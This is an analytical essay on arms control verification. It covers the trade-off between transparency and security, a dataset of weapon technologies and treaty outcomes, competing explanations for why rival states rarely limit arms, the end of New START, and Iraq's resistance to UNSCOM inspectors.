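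Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Drones are highly integrated, while nuclear technology is less so because it is expensive and has few uses. Inspectors checking one use of a highly integrated technology are likely to learn about others. If they visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones, they may learn trade secrets and weaknesses in other military drones. They may also learn how many drones the country could build in wartime and which buildings to bomb to stop production.

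Distinguishability and integration help explain s, the harm that comes with greater transparency in the formal model. Roughly, s is the access needed for each gain in detection multiplied by the harm that each unit of access does. Low distinguishability increases the access needed, and high integration increases the harm. If either the access needed or the harm is small, a deal may still be possible.

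### Four combinations

Arms control has the best prospects for technologies that are easy to recognise and have few uses. According to Vaynman and Volpe, long-range missiles fit this description from around 1970. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later, the missiles went into hardened silos, while the space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch centres, so American analysts could tell them apart.

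Tanks and artillery are easy to recognise, but armies use them nearly everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to limit such weapons either without inspectors or with tightly restricted ones. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. In 1967 a senior American official observed that governments could often find nuclear plants from outside but usually could not know what went on in them without inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 banned further states from acquiring nuclear weapons but let them produce fissile material as long as inspectors from the International Atomic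 Energy Agency (IAEA) could confirm that its uses were peaceful. Although the ban was on bombs, the inspectors mainly watched the material, the safer of the two approaches that Coe and Vaynman contrast.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted IAEA inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Moscow would use the inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they mentioned no danger to the country's other military secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

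West Germany, however, had no nuclear weapons to expose. The treaty did not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to admit inspectors, so the case does not show whether a nuclear-armed state would open its weapons sites to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the superpowers had their own reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and coerced some states into joining. The case is therefore good evidence that inspectors can check civilian nuclear plants at a tolerable risk, but weaker evidence that states signed because the risk was low.

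During the 1970s, space weapons became hard to distinguish from other spacecraft, and spacecraft became widely used. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could identify a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons from orbit but has no provisions for verifying the ban. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces were coming to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies had begun to sell satellite services.

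The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

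Other scholars blame the talks' failure on worsening relations between the superpowers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments managed to sign a treaty on missiles in June of that year. The comparison is useful because it holds the political climate roughly constant. But there is better evidence that officials could not recognise an anti-satellite weapon than that they feared exposure. American officials discussed the recognition problem privately from 1977, whereas the clearest statement of the fear of exposure comes from a public report by an administration that was developing its own anti-satellite missile and had reason to avoid a ban.

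### What the dataset shows

To test their argument more widely, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They scored each technology as low or high on distinguishability, military integration and civilian integration. They split a technology's history where its scores changed, which gave them 29 episodes. For each episode, they recorded whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it used and what obstacles the negotiators faced. They then judged how well the result fitted their theory.

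Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out general technologies such as electricity and semiconductors. This made the test of their theory harder to pass. Most of the excluded technologies would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same scores Vaynman and Volpe expect for artificial intelligence, and no agreement limits them. Including them would have given the theory many easy successes in cases where states had little reason to want limits.

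The counts below come from the full list of episodes in *Dual Use Deception*.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Example | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | long-range missiles since 1970 | few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
| high | high | tanks | no inspectors, or restricted ones | 16 | 16 |
| low | low | nuclear technology | intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 6 | 3 |
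| low | high | spacecraft since 1970 | no workable deal | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Three of the neutral episodes are agreements that victors imposed on defeated states, where the effect of technology is hard to isolate.

Distinguishability accounts for most of the variation in whether states reached an agreement. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced one, compared with 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Integration made no difference to whether states agreed on weapons that were easy to recognise. It may have affected the kind of agreement, since many had no inspectors. But states also leave out inspectors when they can see enough from outside, so the absence of inspectors does not show that states feared exposure.

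Among technologies that were hard to distinguish, agreements were more common where integration was low, but this result depends on a questionable classification. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identically, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they group chemical weapons with nuclear technology, where they expect inspections to be tolerable, and biological weapons with spacecraft, where they do not. These groupings make both cases fit the theory, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification measures.

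They place chemical weapons in the low-integration group because these weapons play a narrow role in armed forces, but they put biological weapons, which they describe in the same way, in the high-integration group. If chemical weapons moved to the high-integration group, agreements would exist for two of five episodes with low integration and two of six with high integration, which is hardly a difference. If biological weapons moved to the low-integration group instead, the pattern would be stronger, with agreements for four of seven low-integration episodes and none of the four high-integration ones. With so few cases, the result can depend on how a single weapon type is classified.

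Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but this is doubtful too. The dataset records that states considered agreements on drones, cyber weapons and spacecraft, but it has no such record for motor vehicles. Perhaps states did not want to limit them, as with electricity.

Scoring whole technologies also leaves out two factors on Coe and Vaynman's list. A technology can be easy or hard to inspect depending on what the agreement limits, as with fissile material and bombs. A banned weapon can also resemble a permitted weapon rather than a civilian product, as at Votkinsk.

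### When better sensors help

Better sensors can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that much depends on whether a state can use the sensors without its rival's consent. Satellites photograph military bases with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new.

Better satellites make some inspections unnecessary and can help with those that are still needed. A state has less reason to hide a base's location from inspectors if its rival can buy a picture of the base from a commercial satellite company. By 2020, one company was selling images that showed details 50 centimetres across.

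The invented figures used earlier to illustrate the formal model show roughly how much this could matter. With satellites that had a 0.2 chance of detecting arming, no deal was possible at s = 1.2. Suppose better satellites raise that chance to 0.35, still below the 0.41 at which inspectors would be unnecessary. Suppose also that inspectors do harm only in proportion to what they add to the satellites' detection rate. A deal is then possible at s = 1.2 if inspections bring the total detection rate to between about 0.45 and 0.53. The highest value of s that permits a deal rises from about 0.77 to 1.7.

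Satellites can endanger the state they watch. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, includes persistent overhead monitoring among the technologies that may threaten or enhance stability. Satellites that could track mobile missiles well enough to count them might also help a rival destroy them, and their owner might respond by hiding them better or building more. A treaty would not add to this danger, as Vaynman says, but the satellites might have made the arms race harder to stop. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2012) similarly warns that more transparency among nuclear powers could in some circumstances set off an arms build-up.

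### When better sensors make inspections more dangerous

A state asked to consent to a sensor will want to know what else it records. Vaynman's answer is demonstrable control, which means that the two sides can limit what a tool collects and the monitored state can confirm that the limit holds. This is easier with a fixed camera than with human inspectors, because the camera's resolution and line of sight can be set in advance. Hosts can decide where inspectors go and can confiscate their notes, but cannot control where they look or find out what they remember.

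Drones are even worse for inspection. They can photograph a site in more detail than a satellite, but they can also stray from the agreed route. To prove that a drone will not stray, its owner might have to reveal software that the owner also uses in weapons. A state might therefore accept a drone flying outside its borders, where it cannot prevent the flight, but refuse to allow the same drone in for an inspection.

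Even well-supervised flights cause suspicion. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly over one another's territory in aircraft with agreed sensors and observable flight paths. The United States withdrew in November 2020 after critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to gather intelligence on American infrastructure, though many experts doubted this.

Better analysis can make an inspection more revealing even if the inspectors do nothing new. If a rival can use AI to combine inspectors' observations with satellite images and intercepted messages, a detail that once seemed harmless may reveal a secret, and the inspected state may no longer have a fair idea of what it needs to hide.

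The same software can therefore help or hurt the chances of a deal. It helps if it lets the rival detect cheating from outside. If outside detection remains inadequate, a deal requires the state to accept inspections that have become more dangerous. In the example with better satellites, a deal would still be possible if s rose from 0.3 to 1.2, but not if it rose to 2.

Better concealment can also have opposing effects. It can make a rival want to see more, because violations are easier to hide, and it can let a state show more, because unrelated secrets are easier to protect. Vaynman suspects that most inventions do both. She also describes a case from 1979 in which the danger was knowledge of a sensor. American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and would learn how to evade them. Some in Congress then doubted whether satellites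 could still verify the second SALT agreement.

Vaynman concludes that inspections may continue to rely mainly on familiar tools, such as cameras and human eyes, because states understand what these tools can reveal. She also suggests that rivals develop new inspection tools together, so that each side knows the tools' limits. This would help with fears about hidden functions, but not when the information needed for verification is itself dangerous, as when a list of bases to inspect is also a list of targets.

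### Estimating severity before the talks

To avoid inferring the trade-off's severity from the outcome of negotiations, analysts need a separate measure. The Alva Myrdal Centre's score for the strictness of verification is unsuitable because it covers only access that states accepted, which excludes failed negotiations. It also does not measure the harm from inspection, since a thorough inspection of an isolated reactor may reveal less than a short walk across an air base.

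A government could make a better estimate by starting with the text of a proposed limit. It would list the sites inspectors would need to visit, how often, and how closely they would have to look. For each site, it would list the other secrets there, cross out those the rival already knows, and judge how long the rest would remain useful to the rival.

It could then test the estimate with a practice inspection. Some of its analysts would play the rival's inspectors at a site where officials had hidden a mock violation. Repeated trials would show how often the team found the violation and what else it learned, both of which are needed to apply the theory. Members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already practise verification scenarios together, though this kind of test would have to be private.

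Scholars seldom have access to such studies. They can use documents written before the talks ended, as Coe and Vaynman do, but an official who dislikes a treaty has reason to exaggerate what inspectors would learn. Warnings about inspection are more convincing when they come from officials who wanted the treaty. Researchers building datasets could remove the outcomes from the case files and have other people score the cases, although almost all experts would recognise the famous ones.

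Predictions about future negotiations avoid this problem. Vaynman and Volpe scored hypersonic vehicles, which are very fast and manoeuvrable, as hard to distinguish and low in integration. Rakotoarimanga (2026) reports in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that all three major nuclear powers are now deploying hypersonic systems. If they negotiate limits, the scores imply they will need intrusive inspections and should be able to tolerate them. The scores may need updating if armed forces find many more uses for these weapons, but researchers should update them before the talks begin.

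## Other explanations for missing agreements

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Each side would have checked the other's compliance largely by satellite, without sending inspectors. The US Senate never ratified the treaty. Fear of what inspectors might learn explains that failure poorly, and scholars have proposed several other reasons why rivals so seldom limit their arms.

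### Opponents at home

Miller (1984) argued in *Politics over Promise* that domestic politics had done as much as anything to stunt arms control. Around 1960, early theorists of nuclear arms control worried about whether the United States could monitor a treaty and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. By 1984, in Miller's view, satellites had made on-site inspection unnecessary and Soviet negotiators had proved tough but serious. Yet between 1971 and 1980, despite almost continuous talks, the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own. Miller looked for the cause inside governments, and focused mainly on the American one because outsiders knew little about Soviet politics.

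Before an American president can negotiate with a rival, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon have to agree on a position. Carter recalled that SALT II took as much negotiation within the United States as with the Soviet Union. Military officers rarely gain from limits on weapons, and senators take their advice seriously, so a president may drop a proposal the officers oppose or offer them something in return for their support. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, backed the first SALT agreements on condition that the administration fund a broad programme of new strategic weapons.

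A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Elections also cause delays. Miller estimates that two years in every four may be bad for arms control, because a new administration spends about a year reviewing policy and an election campaign can take up another. In 1976, when Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, President Ford put the nearly finished SALT II on hold, which he later regretted.

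Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the transparency–security trade-off is usually severe. Each side's hawks won't trust a treaty without intrusive monitoring, which the other side considers too dangerous to allow.

The reply fits one of Miller's own examples fairly well. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but in 1963 he settled for a treaty that allowed them underground because the Joint Chiefs would not support a complete ban. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Moscow would accept no more than three visits a year and called the American demands a cover for spying. More visits would have weakened one of the Joint Chiefs' objections, although they also wanted to keep testing new warheads.

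The reply works less well for SALT II. Some in Congress doubted that satellites could verify the treaty, but Miller attributes its defeat to strong domestic opposition, a quarrel over a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Inspections that posed no security risk would not have removed those obstacles. Yet both governments largely kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986, which makes it a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms. The Senate had blocked the treaty without ending the restraint, so domestic politics may explain the absence of treaties better than the absence of restraint.

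Buying support at home can also make restraint harder to sustain. In the invented example given earlier for the formal model, a deal saves the two states 0.4, and A can deter B from cheating if it detects at least 41% of attempts. If A has to spend half of that saving on its own generals' favourite projects, and these don't change the military balance, it has less to offer B for complying and must detect about 94% of attempts.

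### Who decides how much checking is enough

In their reply, Coe and Vaynman assume that the other side could meet the hawks' standard of verification. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that such standards depend on political beliefs, including beliefs about the rival's intentions and what nuclear weapons are good for. Two officials with the same satellite pictures can disagree about whether fifty hidden missiles would matter, and evidence about missiles will not settle their disagreement.

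In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States would not accept any limits without proof that intrusive inspections would work. In the early 1950s, a State Department panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended a looser standard, under which verification would catch major violations without requiring more openness than Moscow could tolerate. This was close to seeking an agreement that meets both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. By 1961, Schelling and Halperin were arguing that monitoring was adequate if it revealed militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. The first successful spy satellites date from 1960, so technology as well as belief had made the looser standard easier to accept.

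Opponents of a treaty can use a high standard to block it. Gallagher describes how they can demand terms that the other side is bound to refuse, while ensuring that the Senate will reject anything milder. The talks over missiles with several warheads may be an example. In 1970 the United States proposed banning these missiles but made on-site inspection a condition, and Moscow refused. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, blamed the Soviets for the failure to discuss limits seriously. But Miller quotes the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who concluded that "we had not been willing seriously to negotiate" a ban, largely because the American military did not want one.

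If Smith was right, domestic opposition caused the quarrel over inspections, the reverse of what Coe and Vaynman argue in their reply. So a historian who finds that talks broke down over inspections also needs to know whether the side demanding inspections would have signed if it had got them.

These explanations are compatible with a real trade-off. In 1988, according to minutes that Vaynman cites, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh their need for intrusive inspections against the effect of those inspections on American security. But he called this a judgement, and a different administration might have judged differently, even with the same inspectors and the same secrets.

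### After a violation is found

Ikle (1960) argues in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will deter a state from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He developed the point the next year in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought people debating disarmament were preoccupied with how to catch violations and paid too little attention to what would happen to the violator.

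Ikle considered several possible consequences of a violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically. It might also take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. Only the last is clearly a punishment, since a state that merely loses a treaty's benefits is back where it started, perhaps with some new weapons.

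Coe and Vaynman do not discuss Ikle, but their Corollary 2 implies an answer to him. If inspections are perfect and harmless, a state loses nothing by signing, even if it responds weakly when the other side cheats. On this argument, returning to the situation before the agreement is enough punishment, because the cheating state loses its share of the savings.

This answer assumes that signing a treaty does not make a government less willing or able to respond to a violation. Ikle's concern seems most serious when signing does have that effect. A legislature may have cut the weapons budget, engineers may have moved to other work, and leaders who praised the treaty may not want to announce that it has failed. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that the United States wrongly assumes that rivals will comply or can be persuaded to. In the paper's foreword, the strategist Keith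 Payne writes that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

There is some evidence for this. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave it until 2019, although part of the delay came from efforts to bring Russia back into compliance.

A small change to the model shows how much this reluctance could matter. If A responds to a detected violation with probability r, the condition for a deal in the example becomes r × τ ≥ 0.41, where τ is the detection rate. If A always responds, a detection rate of 0.41 is enough. If it responds only half the time, the rate must be about 0.83. If it responds less than 41% of the time, even perfect inspections will not deter B.

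Weak enforcement also makes the trade-off worse. In the earlier mild case, with s = 0.3, any detection rate between about 0.43 and 0.90 supported a deal. If A responds to only half of the violations it detects, it needs a detection rate of about 0.95, which is more than B can safely allow. Observers of the failed talks would see a dispute over inspections, and might not realise that B would have accepted enough inspections to satisfy A if A were more willing to respond to violations.

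Coe and Vaynman's implied answer therefore rebuts the claim that detection is useless when a state would have responded weakly even without a treaty. It does not address cases where the treaty itself weakens the response.

### Arms control as a way to get ahead

Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments often negotiate to gain a military advantage. A state may seek tighter limits on its rival than on itself, or equal limits on a technology in which the rival is ahead. People who favour this approach usually do so partly because they believe that some states are more likely than others to start wars, and that peace depends on keeping those states weaker. They also tend to treat agreements as temporary, to be given up when circumstances change.

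Maurer suggests that the disadvantaged side might sign because it has been tricked or because its leader needs a diplomatic success at home. Each side might also gain a different advantage, or the two might disagree about who will benefit in the long run.

His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned a system with twelve sites. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics and computing would eventually make it far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. But that August the first phase survived a tied Senate vote only because the vice-president supported it. Laird and Packard expected Congress to pay for no more than two sites, so they began to favour strict limits that would hold Moscow to the same number. The State Department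 and the arms control agency also wanted them, because they thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely.

When Congress seemed willing to pay for four missile defense sites, the Pentagon wanted a treaty allowing the United States four for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually settled for equality, and the treaty allowed each side two. It also contained concessions to the Pentagon. A complete ban on sites and tests would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. Officials who shared their outlook also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the United States used in 2002.

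Leaders who believe nuclear superiority is valuable could be wary of any limit. Coe and Vaynman cite James Cameron's 2018 history *The Double Game* for the argument that such beliefs affected American willingness to pursue arms control during the Cold War. Maurer quotes a 1969 memo in which Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Kissinger thought an edge would strengthen a president's resolve in a crisis.

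Coe and Vaynman answer that even someone who favors superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. If both sides expect an arms race to leave the United States ahead, they could agree to an American lead and save the money. This works when the two sides expect the same result, but it fails when both expect to win. In the earlier example, two rivals divide something worth 100 and each spend 10 on weapons. If each expects its weapons to win it 65, each expects to keep 55 after paying for them. A deal would have to give them 110 in total, but there is only 100 to divide. Inspectors could correct a mistake about how many missiles a rival has today, but they could do little to settle a disagreement over whose engineers will do better in ten years.

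Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both sides know each other's prospects, which rules out this kind of disagreement. Their reply also leaves out the possibility that a government wants its rival to waste money, and so sees the rival's savings from a deal as a reason to reject it.

Still, the ABM Treaty suggests that disagreement about the future can also help states reach agreement. Laird and Packard accepted limits partly because they hoped the United States would build a better system later, while their opponents in Washington expected the limits to last. The pursuit of advantage may therefore explain which limits states choose, and how long they keep them, better than it explains why agreements are rare.

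### Limits that arrive when tension falls

Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote about the superpowers' arms race from the 1970s, argued more broadly in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it. In his view, agreements become possible when relations have improved and the need has mostly passed.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, restates the claim for today's rivalries, arguing that meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and they want to overturn it. Dodge similarly argues that adversaries arm to achieve political goals, use negotiations to restrain American programmes, and ignore limits that become inconvenient.

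Coe and Vaynman reject the inference that hostile states will fail to reach an agreement. The two states in their model are rivals from the start, and they claim that with enough monitoring "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests". A state that wants to overturn the existing order can still prefer to make its gains with fewer resources.

The historical record partly supports both sides. More than half of the agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, as Gray would expect. Miller, who was much more sympathetic to arms control, conceded that many treaties banned weapons from places where there were none, such as Antarctica and the seabed. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, the same month that American aircraft mined the harbours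 of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Gray's supporters could reply that these agreements did little to slow the arms race. But this reply risks making the claim impossible to disprove, because any agreement between hostile states would count as unimportant, and any important agreement would count as proof that the states were no longer very hostile. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to measure both hostility and the importance of the limits without looking at the outcome.

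Some of the evidence in the current restatements is also one-sided. Dodge says that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but as Maurer explains, it allowed research, some testing and a small deployment. Dodge also presents the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972 as a response to American restraint, but the United States was not very restrained. According to Miller, the number of warheads by which it led the Soviet Union, counting those each side could deliver, grew over the 1970s.

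### Upheaval in a rival's politics

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman asks why agreements appear when they do and why some have much stricter monitoring than others. She attributes both to domestic political volatility, meaning changes within a state that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests. Such changes make other governments less sure of their beliefs about the state.

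This loss of certainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. Vaynman calls it hedging when a state that had relied on informal restraint now wants a written agreement with light reporting. She calls it risking when a state that had expected cheating now tries a deal with intensive monitoring.

An invented example shows why the same kind of upheaval could lead to different agreements. Suppose a state gains 10 from restraint if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats without being caught. If the state catches the cheating in time, its only loss is from monitoring. Light reporting subtracts 1 from the state's payoff and catches half of all cheating. Intensive inspections subtract 3, including the harm from exposed secrets, and catch 90%.

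| Believed chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light reporting | Intensive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.4 | informal restraint |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | light reporting |
| 50% | −5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | intensive inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.0 | −3.8 | no deal |

A state hedges when its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 5% to 20%, and takes a risk when that estimate falls from 90% to 50%, even though it still thinks cheating is as likely as not. Vaynman emphasises that an agreement does not require the rival to have become trustworthy, or anyone to know whether the new leader is better than the old one.

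Vaynman draws on a catalogue of formal agreements since 1713 and the history of particular negotiations. She opens with the INF Treaty, which the superpowers signed while each was unsure where the other's politics were heading. In late 1986, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress. This is evidence that Soviet officials were watching American politics, but not that this made them more willing to sign. Vaynman says precise accounts are scarce.

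Leaders and cabinets change so often that almost any treaty will follow some upheaval. A useful test of the general argument would therefore compare the rate of agreements after upheavals with the rate in quiet years. Hedging also complicates treaty counts, because two states that write down an informal understanding add to the number of agreements without necessarily building fewer weapons.

Vaynman's argument also seems to conflict with Miller's view that a change of government delays arms control. The two can be reconciled, because Miller writes about what a government can do during its own upheaval and Vaynman about what its rival believes. An American election might make Moscow more willing to risk a deal while leaving Washington unable to negotiate one for a year.

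*Enemies in Agreement* mostly supplements the 2020 theory. It still counts the exposure of secrets as one of the costs of monitoring, and one that can prevent a deal. In the example, if intensive inspections cost more than 4, a state that puts the chance of cheating at 50% will refuse them, regardless of any political change in its rival. But the book revises the claim that a rival's intentions do not matter if there is enough monitoring. In Vaynman's account, whether a state will accept intensive monitoring depends partly on its beliefs about those intentions.

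### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Inspectors from both countries visited missile, submarine and bomber bases from 2011 until March 2020, when the pandemic halted the visits. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. It suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

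Nine years of inspections are good evidence that both sides had been able to accept the trade-off. The weapons and the inspection rules were the same in 2022 as in 2019, so neither can explain Russia's refusal, but the war might. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. If he believed that Washington would pass its inspectors' findings to Ukraine, inspections had become more dangerous for Russia, and its refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's model. But satellites could already photograph the bases, and Russia also stopped sending much of the routine data that the treaty required. Putin may have been refusing inspections to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. Without internal Russian documents, it is hard to tell how much the fear of exposure mattered.

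Ikle's question about what follows detection applies here too, although Russia's refusal was public. In 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation and withheld some of its own data in response, but inspections did not resume. Both governments still said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, so something like a closed deal remained after the open one broke down. This fits poorly with Gray's claim, since the two states professed restraint during their worst confrontation in decades.

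The treaty's expiry needs a separate explanation from the end of its inspections. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments used it in 2021. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, reports that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on talks about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and its newer systems. Moscow wanted to discuss American missile defences. Each side most wanted to limit the other's strengths, as one would expect from Maurer's account.

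Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests asking why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal. Washington offered talks on a successor treaty in 2023, and Moscow turned them down because of American support for Ukraine. The two sides therefore never reached the point where inspections might have proved too revealing. On this point the evidence favours Gray, because political hostility prevented the talks themselves.

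Domestic politics explains less. Gallagher notes that ratifying New START in 2010 was harder than the Obama administration had hoped, and during the process the administration promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex, much as Miller would have predicted. But the Senate approved the treaty, and it had no vote on the extension. Political volatility did not lead to a new agreement either. The Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023 gave Washington reason to wonder about Russia's future, and the American presidency changed hands in January 2025, yet the treaty expired without a successor. Vaynman claims only that volatility makes agreements more likely, so one case does not refute her.

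### What each explanation predicts

- If the transparency–security trade-off is the obstacle, an inspection method that reveals fewer secrets but catches as much cheating should make a deal possible, even if the governments, their beliefs and their weapons stay the same.
- If domestic opposition is the obstacle, governments should fail to ratify limits that satellites can already verify, and should succeed more often when they buy off opponents with other weapons programmes.
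- If verification standards are political choices, they should change when a new party takes office, even if monitoring technology has not changed. Opponents whose demands are met should make new ones.
- If weak enforcement is the obstacle, states should refuse deals even when inspections are reliable and harmless, especially after earlier violations have gone unpunished. They should be more willing to sign when they have a response ready, such as a production line they can restart.
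- If states are seeking advantage, they should propose limits on weapons in which the rival leads and abandon those limits once they expect to pull ahead. Talks should fail when both sides expect to win the race.
- If Gray is right, important limits should follow an improvement in political relations, and better or safer inspections should make little difference while relations remain hostile.
- If Vaynman is right, agreements should be more common soon after upheaval in a rival's politics, before anyone knows where it will lead. Rivals that expected cheating should choose intensive monitoring, and states that expected compliance should choose light reporting.

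## Iraq and Iran: why inspected states resist inspectors

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Over the next seven years, Iraqi officials lied to the inspectors, hid documents and blocked access to buildings. Yet the Americans who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programmes to make them.

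A state that obstructs inspectors when it has no weapons left must have a reason other than hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq's reason was the transparency–security trade-off, but other scholars interpret many of the same Iraqi records differently.

The countries that had defeated Iraq imposed these limits on it, whereas B negotiates its limits in the formal model. As the Arms Control Association explains, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of economic sanctions to its disarmament. The case is therefore better evidence of what inspections can expose than of why rivals fail to reach agreements.

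### The office that guarded Saddam

Coe and Vaynman take most of their evidence on Iraq from political scientist Gregory Koblentz's 2018 study of Saddam Hussein's dealings with the inspectors. Koblentz drew on records that American forces captured in 2003, including Saddam's recordings of his meetings. On some of the tapes, senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security.

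Iraq had reason to worry that inspections would expose Saddam's personal security. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not learn how it hid weapons without also learning something about how it guarded him. Saddam's palaces were big enough to conceal serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of Koblentz, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, which also caused the worst disputes in negotiations.

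UNSCOM tried to accommodate Iraq's concern. In 1996 it began a systematic investigation of how Iraq concealed its weapons, which led to standoffs in March and June at bases of the Special Republican Guard. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that the Guard both oversaw the concealment and protected the regime. That June, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, agreed with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, that inspectors could enter every facility but would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. Iraq continued to obstruct them, perhaps because even these more careful visits would have revealed too much, or perhaps because Iraqi officials were also using a real security concern as an excuse.

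Koblentz's argument concerns the late 1990s. Coe and Vaynman make a broader claim, that Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections "not because it had something to hide". But in 1991 Iraq resisted inspectors to protect a forbidden nuclear weapons programme. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes how Iraqi officials held inspectors in a car park that September to stop them leaving with documents about the programme.

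### What American intelligence got from UNSCOM

UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, so in principle it could have kept Iraqi secrets unrelated to its inspections from Washington. But Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported that American officials had acknowledged using UNSCOM to gather intelligence, and that this included placing eavesdropping equipment in Iraq.

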